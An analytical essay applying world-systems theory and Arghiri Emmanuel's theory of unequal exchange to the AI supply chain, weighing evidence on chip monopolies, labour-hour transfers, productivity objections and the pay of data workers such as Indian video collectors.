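# World-systems theory and the AI supply chain: unequal exchange in chips, computing power, models and data labour

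## The theory's claims and the stages of the AI supply chain

World-systems theory is an approach in sociology and economic history that treats the capitalist world economy as a single unit with one division of labour. The American sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein gave it its best-known form in the 1970s. World-systems theorists sort countries into a rich core, a poor periphery and a semi-periphery between the two, and argue that trade among these zones moves surplus to the core. Surplus is what remains of a product's price after the producer has paid for materials, equipment and wages.

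Several scholars have now applied the theory to artificial intelligence (AI). The theory appeals to them because a handful of companies, most of them American, design the chips and own the data centres on which AI runs, while people in much poorer countries label and check data for low pay. World-systems theorists claim that the companies' profits depend partly on the workers' weak position. This claim goes further than the two facts, which could both be true without trade causing either.

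### From Prebisch to Wallerstein

The idea of a core and a periphery entered economics largely through Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist at the United Nations commission for Latin America. In separate papers in 1949, Prebisch and the economist Hans Singer observed that countries exporting raw materials could buy fewer and fewer manufactured goods with the same quantity of exports. Prebisch concluded that trade between strong and weak economies was unequal, and that governments in the periphery would have to protect their own industries. This went against David Ricardo's older argument that every country gains by specialising in what it does relatively best.

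In the 1960s, dependency theorists such as Andre Gunder Frank argued that the growth of capitalism had itself produced the poverty of poor countries. Frank called this "the development of underdevelopment". These theorists considered a country dependent when decisions made in other countries set its economic options. Their opponents, the modernisation theorists, expected every country to pass through the same stages of growth at its own speed.

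In the first volume of *The Modern World-System* (1974), Wallerstein changed the unit of study from the national economy to the world-economy, a zone with a single division of labour and many states. He treated sixteenth-century Poland and Holland as parts of one world-economy rather than as two economies at different stages. This world-economy took shape in Europe in that century and covered the globe by the nineteenth. In *Dependence in an Interdependent World* (1974), he therefore objected to colleagues who wrote of peripheral capitalism as though it obeyed economic laws of its own. The existence of many states also mattered, because no world government could legislate against sellers as a class, and a seller with a friendly government at home could ask it to intervene in the market on its behalf.

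Wallerstein also insisted that the system has a middle zone, the semi-periphery. According to the sociologist Karatasli, world-systems scholars were criticising two schools at once. They argued against modernisation theorists that the gap between top and bottom had always widened, and against dependency theorists that a third group of countries had always stood in between. Wallerstein gave two reasons why the system needs that group. Governments and peoples in the middle tend to compare themselves with those below them, which makes a united revolt less likely, and owners need somewhere to move production when wages in the core rise. These reasons explain what the semi-periphery does for the system, but not why Brazil is in it and Bolivia is not.

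### What core and periphery describe

The most usable definition comes from Giovanni Arrighi and Jessica Drangel, who in 1986 applied the terms "core" and "peripheral" to activities. A core activity is a stage of production that captures a large share of the surplus in its supply chain, usually because few firms can do it. A peripheral activity captures little or none, usually because many producers compete and wages are low. Babones (2005), in *The Country-Level Income Structure of the World-Economy*, quotes the implication for countries: "All states enclose within their boundaries both core and peripheral activities." The United States, for example, has both chip designers and fruit pickers. Core activities predominate in a core country and peripheral activities in a peripheral country, while a semi-peripheral country has a roughly even mix.

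In 1974, Wallerstein distinguished core from peripheral activities mainly by wages. The core trades high-wage products for the periphery's low-wage ones, so a peripheral worker puts in many hours to obtain what a core worker makes in one. This is unequal exchange, meaning trade at market prices in which one side gives up much more labour than it receives. In later work, Wallerstein emphasised monopoly. An activity is core-like to the degree that a few firms control it, and states create much of that control through patents, subsidies, trade restrictions and government purchases at generous prices. These firms earn monopoly rent, which is profit above the competitive level, because rivals cannot enter the market.

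High wages and monopoly usually occur at the same stages of a supply chain, but not always. A company can pay very high salaries and earn no surplus because competition keeps its prices down. A mine can pay its miners badly and still earn a monopoly rent for its owners, who may live on another continent. The AI industry has possible examples of both.

Nobody has a tally of each country's activities, so Arrighi and Drangel inferred the mix from income per head. They drew two boundaries. Countries below the upper one have little power to improve their mix of activities, and those below the lower one have little power even to stop it from getting worse. Arrighi and Drangel wanted a firmer classification than Wallerstein's 1979 list, whose semi-periphery included Norway, Zaire, China and Vietnam and held well over half of the world's population. Some colleagues doubt that the zones have distinct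 boundaries. Babones reports that Christopher Chase-Dunn prefers a continuous hierarchy of power and treats the zones as a useful metaphor. Average income also indicates very little about a country's control over a particular stage of production, which limits its use in studying a single industry.

### Zones that persist, countries that move

The theory claims that the three zones persist and that few countries pass from one to another. Readers often take this to mean that poor countries must stay poor, or that each country has a fixed role. Wallerstein denied this in the 1974 article, describing "constant and patterned movement" in the hierarchy as economic actors compete for its positions.

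Products also move between zones. Sixteenth-century Poland, in the periphery, sold wheat to Holland and bought textiles. By the mid-twentieth century, peripheral countries were making textiles, and core countries were exporting wheat alongside electronic equipment. Wallerstein concluded that one should never identify a product with a zone, but look at wages and profit margins at a given time. He roughly estimated that a monopoly on a leading product lasts perhaps thirty years. Then competitors enter, margins shrink, production moves to cheaper places, and the owners put their capital into something new.

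Wallerstein held that not all states can "develop" at once, because those that rise do so at the expense of others that decline. The 1974 article describes three routes out of the periphery. A government can take advantage of a slump or war that weakens foreign competitors, as Brazil and Mexico did after 1929 by making goods they had previously imported. It can court multinational companies, as Ivory Coast and Kenya did. Or it can try self-reliance, as Tanzania did, though Wallerstein was guarded about this route. All three lead to the semi-periphery rather than the core, and even that move is rare. Babones found that only 17 of 103 countries changed zone lastingly between 1975 and 2002.

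The weak point is the phrase "at the expense of". If a zone is a relative position, one country can rise only if another falls, but this follows from the definition and doesn't show exploitation. Every country could grow richer while the ranking stayed the same. Taiwan and South Korea industrialised quickly between the 1950s and the 1980s, which strict dependency theorists struggled to explain. Wallerstein's reformulation counts them among the minority of countries that succeed. If the theory can accommodate countries that rise as easily as those that don't, its testable claims must be about how many rise and where the surplus goes meanwhile.

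### The stages of the AI supply chain

Answering that for AI requires knowing who does what. In *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025) traced the chain behind ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, from mines to electronic waste. Eight stages in between matter most here.

Chip design comes first. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of the top-end market. It designs its chips but does not own the factories that make them.

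Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto thin silicon wafers. The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds those machines.

Fabrication turns the wafers into chips. Muldoon and colleagues report that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has about 90 per cent of the market for AI chips. TSMC still does most of this work in Taiwan, though it has built plants in Arizona. Samsung, in South Korea, is a competitor with a far smaller share.

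An AI chip is of little use without fast access to data. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, supply stacks of fast memory, and packaging then joins the memory and processor in one unit. The most demanding packaging happens mainly in Taiwan. According to Timcke's *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (2026), routine assembly takes place across Southeast Asia, in countries such as Malaysia and Vietnam.

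Data centres house thousands of chips and provide the power and cooling they need. They supply compute, the computing power used to train and run models. The United States had nearly 5,500 data centres in 2025, far more than any other country. Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, three American hyperscalers (companies with very large cloud data centres), hold about two thirds of the world's cloud capacity.

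In model training, a developer runs huge quantities of data through those chips until the model performs well. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are mostly in the United States, and their nearest competitors are Chinese firms. Universities have largely dropped out of this work. Timcke cites a Stanford count in which companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023.

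Data labour is paid human work that labels, writes, ranks or checks the data used to train and test AI. Much of it takes place in lower-wage countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, usually through subcontractors or online platforms. The supply chain differs between developers, however. Muldoon and colleagues point out that a Chinese developer would have different suppliers and would send its annotation work to inland parts of China.

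Use is the last stage and the most widely spread, since anyone with an internet connection can buy access to a model. It is also the stage where the most countries take part only as customers.

In practice, the same data centres serve both training and use, and the companies in the chain finance, supply and compete with one another at the same time. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study that extracted links between organisations from public data, found that the structure is closer to a network than to a line or a tree. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) uses the term "value chain" instead of "supply chain", because a supply chain records only the flow of inputs, while a value chain also records how much value each step adds. The value added matters most for world-systems theory because it is a theory about surplus.

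Taiwan's chip manufacturing is a strong candidate for a core activity on Arrighi and Drangel's definition. Taiwan makes chips to other companies' designs, which would be the badly paid part of the business in clothing or shoes, but hardly anyone else can do the work. South Korea, which Wallerstein classed as semi-peripheral at the beginning of the twenty-first century, holds the equivalent place in memory chips.

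### Who has applied the theory to AI

The most direct application is *Artificial Intelligence and the Reconfiguration of Global Inequality*, a paper on the "Digital South" for the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026. It argues that AI-driven capitalism "does not transcend but rather reorganizes" relations between core and periphery. It says Northern technology firms push economic, social and ecological costs onto poorer countries through data extraction, low-paid digital work, environmental damage and dependence on foreign infrastructure. Shifting costs onto poorer countries differs from drawing surplus from them. A data centre may strain a region's water supply without any transfer of labour through trade, so the argument for unequal exchange needs evidence on wages, prices and profits.

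Drawing on Arrighi's history of leading powers, in which capital moves from production to finance as a power declines, Timcke reads the AI investment boom as a symptom of American decline. Timcke argues that surplus in the supply chain flows from annotators, assembly workers and miners to the companies that control intellectual property, computing capacity and access to markets. Timcke also calls it unequal exchange when companies collect writing in Swahili, Yoruba, Amharic and other languages for training without paying anyone. That stretches the term, because without a price there is no trade. And since Timcke puts English at roughly 60 to 70 per cent of training data, much of the unpaid writing presumably came from rich countries. Timcke does see some openings for developers in Africa, who know local languages and institutions better than American companies do, and notes that adapting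 an existing model costs far less than training one.

World-systems scholars disagree on where China belongs. *Revisiting World-Systems Theory in the Age of Dual-Core Competition* (2026) treats the United States and China as two cores, with the old hierarchy surviving beneath them and operating through chokepoints in trade, finance and technical standards. *Theorising the Interregnum* (2026) puts China with Russia in a "semi-core" that challenges the West from outside. Timcke thinks China is unlikely to succeed the United States as leader in the medium term. This disagreement makes the theory harder to apply to the AI supply chain, much of which runs through China or around it.

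Researchers in neighbouring traditions have reached compatible findings. In their introduction to a special issue of *Globalizations* on South America, Vivares, Albornoz and Martens write that AI reproduces the asymmetry between centre and periphery through data extraction and technological dependency. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a case study across Europe, Africa and Latin America, found continuity with companies' earlier offshoring of electronics and textile work.

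Economists explain much the same geography by a different mechanism. *AI in a Fragmenting World* also finds frontier innovation in only a few economies, but it treats supply-chain work and AI adoption as ways for other countries to gain, and trade barriers as a threat to those gains. This conflicts with Wallerstein's argument that a semi-peripheral country often does better by cutting its foreign trade, even balanced trade, and keeping its home market for its own producers.

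### Four predictions

Applied to AI, world-systems theory yields four predictions that could fail, though critics have long complained that its proponents make claims no evidence could overturn.

1. Low-wage labour is exchanged for high-wage labour. Countries that supply data labour and assembly should give up many more hours of work than they get back in chips, computing and AI services, and differences in productivity should not account for the whole gap. If they do, ordinary trade economics is enough.

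2. Surplus gathers where entry is blocked. Profit margins should be highest at the stages that few firms can perform, and they should fall when rivals break in. Lasting high margins at a stage open to many competitors would count against this, and so would a closed stage that earns nothing.

3. Powerful states defend those stages. They should subsidise them, protect them, and use export controls, laws that forbid or license the sale of a technology to foreign buyers, to keep others out. Governments worried about military security would do many of the same things, so the telling cases are those in which a state's policy costs its own most profitable firms money.

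4. Few countries rise. Countries that now supply data labour or routine assembly should seldom acquire chip design, fabrication or frontier models of their own. Three or four of them doing so within a couple of decades would be hard to explain away.

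## How trade can transfer labour from low-wage to high-wage countries

The first prediction, that low-wage countries give up many more hours of work than they get back, comes from *Unequal Exchange* (1969) by the Greek economist Arghiri Emmanuel. He wanted to explain why poor countries' exports could buy less over time, as Prebisch had observed. Economists usually blamed weak demand for raw materials. In *Unequal Exchange Revisited*, Emmanuel (1975) objected that the demand for cocoa is simply the demand for chocolate, so demand could hardly explain why chocolate workers in Europe earned 20 to 40 times as much as cocoa growers in Ghana, after allowing for skill.

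### Why profits even out and wages do not

Emmanuel starts from the premise that capital moves between countries more easily than workers do. Investors can put money into foreign plantations or factories, and they prefer places where it earns the most. This raises output there, competition pushes prices down, and profit rates in different countries move towards a common level. Most workers cannot follow higher wages across borders, so wages stay far apart. Emmanuel thought politics set these wages, through strong trade unions in rich countries and the suppression of unions in the colonies.

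When low wages in a poor country bring owners exceptional profits, the profits attract new competitors, who drive the price down until profit returns to the common rate. The saving on wages then passes to the buyers, many of them abroad. If owners could keep it, the money might stay in the country.

A simple price formula captures this:

p = (1 + r)(c + wL)

Here p is the price of one unit of a good, r the profit rate, c the cost of materials, w the hourly wage and L the hours of work. Suppose two countries each make a different good, and the goods differ only in the wage paid to the workers who make them.

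| | High-wage country | Low-wage country |
|---|---|---|
| Materials (c) | 10 | 10 |
| Hours of work (L) | 10 | 10 |
| Hourly wage (w) | 10 | 1 |
| Total cost (c + wL) | 110 | 20 |
| Price at a 20% profit rate (p) | 132 | 24 |

The low-wage country must sell 5.5 units of its own good to buy one unit of the high-wage good. Its workers spent 55 hours making those units, while the high-wage good took 10 hours to make. Owners in both countries earned the same 20 per cent, and both goods sold at the going price. The exchange ratio of 5.5 is smaller than the wage ratio of 10 because materials cost the same in both places. If the low wage doubled to 2, the price of the low-wage good would rise to 36, and the low-wage country would exchange about 37 hours of work for the high-wage good instead of 55.

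This formula holds the profit rate constant, but a wage rise in one country can lower the rate in both. In one of Emmanuel's examples, country A spends 240 on materials and 60 on wages, country B spends 120 and 60, and their combined output is worth 600. Profit is therefore 120 on costs of 480, or 25 per cent, and the two products sell for 375 and 225. If A's wages then rise by a third, to 80, and output stays the same, profit falls to 100 on costs of 500, or 20 per cent, and the prices become 384 and 216. A's workers gain 20, of which 11 comes from the profits of A's owners and 9 from those of B's owners, although B's costs and output have not changed.

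Critics of Marx had long complained that this kind of arithmetic measures inputs in hours of labour and outputs in prices. Emmanuel therefore redid the calculation with simultaneous equations in which every input has a price. In his example, doubling the wage in one of two countries raised the price of its product by about 23 per cent and cut the common profit rate from 10 to 6.4 per cent. The general theorem is that when a country's wages rise for political reasons, its product becomes more expensive relative to other products and the profit rate falls everywhere.

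Emmanuel wrote that "one sells cheaply because one is poor", whereas most economists held that cheap exports make a country poor. Timber kept its price because the Swedish, Finnish and Canadian workers who cut it had strong unions. Oil was cheap before the price rises of the 1970s because it came from countries where workers lived at subsistence.

Emmanuel also concluded that most workers in rich countries benefited from this transfer. Paying every worker in the non-communist world the average American wage of 1969 would have cost $7.4 trillion, while total income there was $1.8 trillion. But this calculation holds output fixed, and poor countries would produce much more with better equipment.

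### The assumption about what each side makes

Emmanuel assumed that wages do not simply follow the labour market, and he cited the Depression as evidence. Unemployment reached 36 per cent in the United States and 7 per cent in Italy, yet American wages remained three to four times as high as Italian ones. He also assumed that profit rates tend to equalise between countries, and supported this with figures that Klaus Busch had used to try to refute him. American manufacturing firms earned 11.2 per cent a year on investments in poor countries between 1951 and 1970 and 11.7 per cent in rich ones. These averages for multinational companies are more than fifty years old and do not show whether profits are equal along the AI supply chain.

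A third assumption, that each side makes goods the other does not, matters more than the other two. If both countries could make the same good in ten hours, nobody would pay 132 for something on sale at 24. High-wage producers would have to close, or low-wage producers would sell at just under 132 and keep the difference. In the second case, their large profits would draw in investors, who would compete for workers and push wages up. Either way, the gap that produces the 55 hours could not last.

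Emmanuel's typical exchange was cocoa for cars. He supposed that a British car took 500 hours to make and would take Ghana 1,500 or 2,000, while a ton of cocoa took Ghana 200 or 300 hours and would take Britain several thousand. Each country would need far more labour to make the other's product. The AI supply chain easily meets half of this condition, since no country that specialises in data labour also makes advanced chips. The other half is doubtful, because people in rich countries label and check data too.

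Emmanuel's formula does not explain why the low-wage country cannot make the high-wage country's product. The reason has to come from outside the formula, from barriers such as patents, the cost of factories or decades of accumulated skill, most of which also protect monopolies.

### The monopoly route

A company without rivals can also receive more labour than it gives when wages are equal. If wages are 10 in both countries, each good costs 110 to make. The competitive seller still charges 132, but the company without rivals charges 330, three times its costs. Its customers must sell 2.5 units of their own good to buy one of its units, so they exchange 25 hours of their work for 10 hours of its employees' work. If the customers' wage is 1 instead of 10, the two effects multiply, and they give up almost 138 hours for the same 10.

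Emmanuel knew of this route and set it aside. He thought there was little to say about monopoly beyond the fact that monopolists set high prices. He also worried that poor countries would end up campaigning for free trade, which he did not think would help them. He called the idea that large corporations earn unusually high profits "mythical" and said nobody had even looked for proof. He conceded that if monopoly was more common in rich countries, their exporters would be charging foreigners for "super-profits" on top of "super-wages". Only monopoly in poor countries would weaken the theory. Oil exporters had just provided a case by raising their price together and gaining some $100 billion without any prior rise in wages.

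If wage differences drive the transfer, as Emmanuel argued, profit rates should be similar in rich and poor countries, and the benefit should go to well-paid workers and buyers of cheap goods. If monopoly drives it, profit rates should differ widely between stages of the supply chain, and the benefit should go mainly to shareholders, while customers everywhere, including in rich countries, pay the inflated price. Equal wages would end the transfer Emmanuel described but not monopoly profit, which a new competitor could reduce without raising pay in the low-wage country.

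Who gains when an AI company finds cheaper labour depends on what happens to the price of the final product. If competition forces the company to pass on the saving, users gain, as Emmanuel expected. If the company keeps it, the saving should appear in the margins of a chip maker or a software firm.

Buyers can also have monopoly power when a few large customers face many small suppliers and can hold down the prices they pay. Scholars of global value chains usually attribute low incomes in supplier countries to this buying power and to lead firms' control of brands, patents and designs. *Comparative Advantage and Exploitation* (Sarkar 2026) treats buying power as one of the things that keep wages low. On this reading, low wages are partly a result of monopoly, and the two mechanisms are hard to separate when the same few companies buy the labour and sell the product.

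### Counting the hours

The most ambitious estimate of the transfer, *Unequal exchange of labour in the world economy* (Hickel, Hanbury Lemos and Barbour, 2024), counts embodied labour, which is all the hours that went into a traded good or service, including its parts and materials. Emmanuel's example leaves out the labour inside c, which can be substantial in a real product. For example, a tablet computer sold in the United States might be assembled in China from South Korean components that contain parts from the Philippines.

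Hickel and colleagues counted the labour behind trade using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. From these tables they calculated the output that a finished product requires at every stage of production, then multiplied each industry's output in each country by the hours of work it takes per unit. In matrix form, F = q(I − A)⁻¹y, where A lists what each industry buys per unit of its own output, y holds final purchases, q holds hours of work per unit of output, and I is the identity matrix. F gives the hours that workers in each place contributed to consumption in every other place. The data came from EXIOBASE, a database of 200 product sectors covering 44 countries and five groups of remaining countries.

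In 2021 the rich countries of the global North imported goods and services containing 906 billion hours of work from the rest of the world, the global South. They exported 80 billion hours in return, a ratio of 11 to 1. The difference, 826 billion hours, equals a year's work by 369 million people at Southern working hours, and was nearly half of all the labour the North consumed.

Differences in the kind of work do not explain the net transfer of labour from South to North. Averaged over 1995 to 2021, the North imported 4 times as much high-skilled labour from the South as it exported, 17 times as much medium-skilled labour and 29 times as much low-skilled labour. It was also a net importer in every sector, importing 11 times as much labour as it exported in manufacturing and 6 times as much in services. Southern wages were 87 per cent lower than Northern ones for high-skilled work, 93 per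 cent lower for medium-skilled and 95 per cent lower for low-skilled. A high-skilled worker in the South earned 68 per cent less than a low-skilled worker in the North.

The ratio rose from 17 to 1 in the mid-1990s to 21 to 1 in 2003–2005, then fell to about 10 to 1 by 2015, mostly because China's position improved. Since then it has stopped improving. A single large country was able to weaken the mechanism this much in ten years, so it is not inevitable, though most of the gap remained.

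The 11-to-1 ratio of Southern to Northern hours mostly reflects the wage gap, so how much the figure of 826 billion hours proves is uncertain. At the average wages in Hickel and colleagues' data, €1.62 an hour in the South and €24.95 in the North, the Southern hours cost about €1.5 trillion and the Northern hours about €2 trillion. When trade roughly balances in money like this, anyone who knows the wage gap can roughly predict the ratio of hours. The reason for the wage gap is still an open question. Hickel and colleagues also valued the net hours at €16.9 trillion, which is what Northern workers would have charged to do them. Nobody received that sum, and Northern buyers would have bought far less at such a price.

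The study has further limits as evidence about AI. The data end in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before most of the AI boom. EXIOBASE's figures for much of the period since 2011 are also estimates based on partial data. Taiwan and South Korea count as part of the North, so chips sold by TSMC and SK Hynix appear as Northern labour. Data labour would fall within services, the sector with the smallest imbalance, and has no separate figure.

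A measure based on money gives the opposite result. Nievas and Piketty (2025), in *Unequal Exchange and North-South Relations*, compiled data on trade flows and balances of payments for 57 territories from 1800 to 2025. According to *Uneven Development Without Social Relations*, a critique from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, they find that foreign transfers ran from South to North before 1914 but have run from North to South since 1970, as aid and as money that migrants send home. Işıkara and Mokre (2025), in *Coopt, Empty, Eviscerate*, praise the dataset but accuse Nievas and Piketty of emptying the concept of unequal exchange. They have a point about the concept, because when 5.5 units at 24 pay for one unit at 132, the trade balances exactly and a balance of payments cannot show the 55 hours. Both results can be right, since Nievas and Piketty measure payments and Hickel and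 colleagues measure hours of labour.

### Does the low-wage side lose?

The American economist Paul Samuelson defended the ordinary theory of trade against Emmanuel in *Illogic of neo-Marxian doctrine of unequal exchange* (1979, first published in 1976). An exchange of unequal hours of labour does not prove that a country loses, as David Ricardo's example shows. Portugal needs 80 hours to make a unit of wine and 90 to make a unit of cloth, while England needs 120 and 100. If one unit of cloth exchanges for one of wine, England trades the product of 100 hours of work for the product of 80. It still gains, because making the wine at home would have taken 120 hours. Portugal also gains, because it spends 80 hours on wine to get cloth that would have taken it 90 to make.

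The same reasoning applies to the example with wages of 10 and 1. If the low-wage country would need 100 hours to make the high-wage good itself, it saves 45 hours by trading 55 hours' work for it. Refusing the trade because the other side had worked only 10 hours would leave it poorer.

Meran and Schwarze (2025), in *Unveiling Ecological Unequal Exchange*, extend this objection to measures of physical flows in general. They dispute the claim, modelled on Emmanuel's comparison of hours, that rich countries exploit poor ones by importing more natural resources than they export. In a Ricardian model with many goods, they find no systematic relation between the net flow of resources and how countries share the gains from trade. For example, a gift from North to South makes the South better off but need not improve its balance of resources. Their proof concerns resources, but a net count of hours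 has the same weakness.

Emmanuel's supporters can accept nearly all of this. They object to the terms of the trade, and the low-wage country might gain more on other terms. In Ricardo's example, both countries gain at any price between 8/9 and 12/10 of a unit of cloth for a unit of wine. The theorem of comparative advantage guarantees that this range exists, but does not show that any particular price within it is fair. Samuelson's objection refutes the claim that unequal hours show a country would be better off without trade, but not the claim that low wages, or a lack of rival buyers, push the price towards one end of the range.

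### Productivity and the value of an hour

Charles Bettelheim, a French economist and fellow Marxist, also raised the productivity objection, in a debate with Emmanuel that fills four appendices of Emmanuel's book. Bettelheim held that wages differ mainly because production is more advanced in some countries than in others. A worker with modern machinery quickly produces the equivalent of a day's wage and may spend most of the day producing surplus for the employer. In Marx's terms, the well-paid worker might therefore be more exploited than the low-paid one.

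If a high-wage worker earns and produces ten times as much per hour as a low-wage worker, labour costs the same per unit of output in both countries. One hour of high-wage labour will then exchange for ten hours of low-wage labour, but neither country will have bought the other's goods cheaply.

Emmanuel replied that any difference in output between equally skilled workers comes from better equipment, and that the price already includes a profit on that equipment. Adding higher wages, he argued, charges the buyer twice for the same advantage. His argument holds only if a worker's pay should depend on personal skill and effort alone. Most economists would answer that machines raise the output of whoever operates them, so employers with more machines bid more for workers.

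Evidence on the size of the wage gap supports Emmanuel more. Sarkar reports that American garment workers earn about 30 times as much as those in Bangladesh but produce 2 to 3 times as much. Productivity would then leave a factor of 10 to 15 unexplained. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott, a critic of unequal exchange, used tonnes of steel per worker to calculate that American steelworkers are 6.7 times as productive as Indian ones. An article in the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut accepts that figure as roughly right and attributes it to machinery and skill, but argues that it could justify at most a wage gap of the same size.

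Comparisons within one industry, however, leave out what workers could earn elsewhere in the economy. A garment factory in Bangladesh needs to pay only a little more than its workers could earn on farms or in small shops, where output per hour is low. Wages in an efficient export industry can therefore be far below what its output would suggest, even if no employer has special power. Emmanuel could agree, since he also thought that something outside the export industry fixed the wage. He would call the resulting cheapness a transfer, whereas a trade economist would call it the natural consequence of a poor economy. The garment figures are consistent with both views.

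Sarkar's model is the newest formal attempt to let both technology and pay differ between countries, and it drops Emmanuel's assumption that each side makes goods the other cannot. Each country has a rate of exploitation, ε, the ratio of unpaid to paid working time, so a good that takes a hours to make costs a/(1 + ε) paid hours. Suppose that a shirt takes three hours to make in the South and one in the North, and that workers receive a seventh of the value they create in the South (ε = 6) and half in the North (ε = 1). The shirt then costs 0.43 paid hours in the South and 0.50 in the North, so the South exports shirts even though it takes three times as long to make them.

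The result is sound, but measured pay shares are far from the values it needs. Sarkar calculates ε from labour's share of income, which Hickel and colleagues put at 47.5 per cent in the South and 54.7 per cent in the North for 2017 to 2021. With shares this close, Southern producers could offset a disadvantage of only about 15 per cent in hours, far less than the factor of three. Particular industries may well differ from the national average, but most of the wage gap between rich and poor countries comes from differences in income per hour worked, not from how that income is divided between workers and owners.

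Supporters answer that income per hour depends on prices. If a powerful buyer forces down the price of a shirt, the seamstress's measured productivity falls even if she sews as fast as before. Hickel and colleagues therefore refuse to use the standard productivity statistics. They accept that differences in physical productivity may explain some of the imbalance, but say that only comparing physical output in similar industries could show how much. They doubt that these differences explain most of it, because export factories in the South often use modern equipment and because companies would not move production there unless labour was cheaper per unit of output as well as per hour. They add that the North has no coffee or coltan industry to compare with.

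Hickel and colleagues also argue that where Southern producers do use outdated methods, the reason is often that labour is too cheap to be worth replacing with machines. Emmanuel, in *Myths of Development versus Myths of Underdevelopment*, describes an older version of this idea, the traditional Marxist view that low wages confine a country to labour-intensive work whose low productivity keeps wages low. This is a plausible account of how poverty persists. But Hickel and colleagues also count the extra hours worked in such cases as unequal exchange. This treats a productivity gap as evidence of a transfer, so the gap can no longer be used as evidence against one.

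A more basic difficulty is whether an hour of work in one country is comparable to an hour in another. Hickel and colleagues match workers by occupation and education, which accounts for differences in skill but not in output. Marx thought that the world market treats the labour of a more productive nation as more intense, so that an hour of it counts for more. On that view, ten high-wage hours might be worth 55 simple ones, and the exchange in the example would be equal. In *The status of China's international division of labour from Marx's theory*, Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from the same passage but conclude that the higher value the market gives to productive labour is how surplus moves between countries. Data cannot resolve this disagreement, because the answer depends on whether one defines equality as equal time or equal output.

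### Class relations and development

The American historian Robert Brenner criticised a different part of the theory in *The Origins of Capitalist Development* (1977), arguing that Marxist writers such as Frank and Wallerstein had pushed class relations out of the centre of their accounts. They reversed Adam Smith's claim that trade brings development, arguing that it brings underdevelopment, but kept his assumption that trade decides the outcome. Brenner thought the outcome depended on how the owners of the means of production get their income from those who do the work. The same grain trade could enrich a region where tenant farmers had to compete by improving their methods, and leave another stagnant where lords could demand more labour from serfs. In *On the Origins of Capitalist Development*, Fine considered Brenner's critique important because unequal exchange had become such a popular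 explanation of underdevelopment.

Emmanuel has a partial answer, since in his model the balance of power between workers and employers sets wages before trade begins. He also agreed with much of Brenner's conclusion. He argued that the transfer itself does not hold back poor countries or speed up rich ones, because the gain goes into the consumption of well-paid workers, while growth depends on investment. In his view, low wages hold back poor countries directly, by keeping their markets small and giving employers no reason to buy machines. His example was the United States, where expensive labour in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries attracted capital and encouraged mechanisation.

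Hickel and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that the persistence of poverty is "in large part" an effect of appropriation through unequal exchange. Their evidence does not support this. The hours are evidence that Southern workers do a great deal of work for Northern consumers, but not that the same hours would have built hospitals and houses if there had been less trade. Landlords, owners and governments in the exporting countries would have helped decide how those hours were used, and Brenner's criticism applies fully here.

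### What would count as unequal exchange

If both sides do better by trading than they would alone, that is an ordinary gain from trade, however many hours each gave up. Showing that the exchange is unequal requires more, starting with evidence that the imbalance in hours remains after allowing for what workers produce in an hour. In the example with wages of 10 and 1, if low-wage workers produced a third as much per hour as high-wage workers at comparable tasks, their 55 hours would count as about 18, still well above 10. If they produced less than about a fifth as much, no imbalance would remain to explain.

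The remaining gap must then come from a weak bargaining position. Workers may be unable to emigrate or form a union, or suppliers may have only two or three possible customers. The test is whether changing that position would change the price. If a rival buyer's arrival raises pay without any rise in output per hour, the earlier price reflected a lack of alternatives.

Meran and Schwarze prefer a criterion from the American economist John Roemer, under which a group is exploited if it would do better by withdrawing from the present arrangement to a feasible alternative with a fairer division of resources. This avoids comparing hours, but the dispute is then about which alternatives are feasible and fair. Almost any poor country would be better off with an equal share of the world's capital, so the criterion may show that wealth is unfairly distributed without showing anything about trade.

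Data labelling for AI is unusually well suited to the stricter test. A company can send the same task to a worker in Nairobi and a worker in Ohio and score both answers against the same standard. Cocoa farmers and car workers can't be compared this way because they make different products. If the two labellers' pay differs far more than their speed and accuracy, productivity at the task cannot explain the difference. Wages in the rest of the Kenyan economy still might explain it, so the comparison also needs evidence about which other employers are hiring and whether the workers could refuse the job.

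## Data labour: wages, subcontracting and automation

Data labour is the stage of the AI supply chain that most closely resembles the low-wage exporter in Emmanuel's model. A few large companies buy the work, people in dozens of countries compete to do it, and hourly pay can differ between countries by a factor of seven or more. Whether this is unequal exchange also depends on how much of the pay gap reflects output per hour, and on who keeps the difference. Both are hard to find out because buyers and intermediaries keep their contracts confidential, and very few records include both the buyer's price and the worker's pay for the same hour.

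### What an hour of video earns

The fullest set of recent prices comes from India, where start-ups collect video of human hands at work, filmed from the worker's viewpoint, and sell it to companies that build humanoid robots. *时薪多1块8，工人亲手教AI抢自己饭碗* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Sunita Rathore, 43, who sorts plastic at a recycling yard in western Delhi with an iPhone strapped to her head. She earns an extra 150 rupees (less than $2) for each hour she films and does not know where the footage goes. Detailed labels, which record things like which hand holds a knife and which way the blade faces, at least double the price of the footage.

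| Who gets paid | Price per hour of footage |
|---|---|
| Worker who films | Under $2 |
| Start-up, for raw video | Over $7 |
| Start-up, for video with detailed labels | $15–30 |
| American supplier of comparable video | At least three times the Indian price |

The worker gets about a quarter of the price of the raw video, and the start-up has to spend part of the rest on equipment, recruiting factories and storing the files. One of these firms, Build AI, has put headsets on 14,000 workers and collected over a million hours of video. At $7 an hour, the whole collection would sell for about $7 million, a third of the $22 million the company has raised from investors. A start-up could earn much more by selling the same hour to several robot makers, but the worker's share would shrink with each sale.

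The buyers' gain is easier to see. The founder of Awign, an Indian company that sells labelled video, says American footage costs at least three times as much as the company's own. This is partly a sales pitch, but if it is right, a developer saves $30 or more on each hour of labelled video. Emmanuel expected this result, arguing that competition among suppliers passes much of the saving on wages to customers abroad.

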